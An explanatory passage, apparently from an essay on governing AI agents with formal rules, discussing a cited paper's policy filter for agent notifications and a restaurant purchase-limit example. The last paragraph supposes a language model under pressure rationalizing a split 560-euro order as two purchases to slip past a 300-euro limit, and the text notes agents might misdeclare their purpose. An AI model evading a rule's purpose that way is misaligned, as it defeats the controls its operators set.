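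Formal norms have the opposite weakness: they miss cases that their authors did not foresee. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a shared knowledge base that notifies agents about new material on their topics, with a software filter that withholds any item whose policy excludes the agent. In a test with synthetic data, 78 of 158 notifications broke a policy without the filter, and none of 80 did with it.

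One policy lets contributors opt out of marketing use. Its formula excludes agents that declare their purpose as "marketing" but admits those that declare "mixed". Someone who read "not for marketing" in plain words would probably ask what a "mixed" agent's other purposes were. Johnson's test could not reveal this gap because it used the same formula to identify violations. The filter also relies on agents to declare their purpose truthfully.

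The restaurant company would have the same trouble with its limit. A buyer could ask the seller to split a 560-euro lot into two of 280 euros, and software that checks each purchase against a 300-euro limit would pass both. A language model that reads the rule can infer that the split defeats the rule's purpose, but under pressure to buy fish it might instead rationalize the lots as separate purchases. The company could prevent this with a limit on total daily spending, but the software would then stop the buyer from replacing a spoiled crate unless it could refer that case to the manager.
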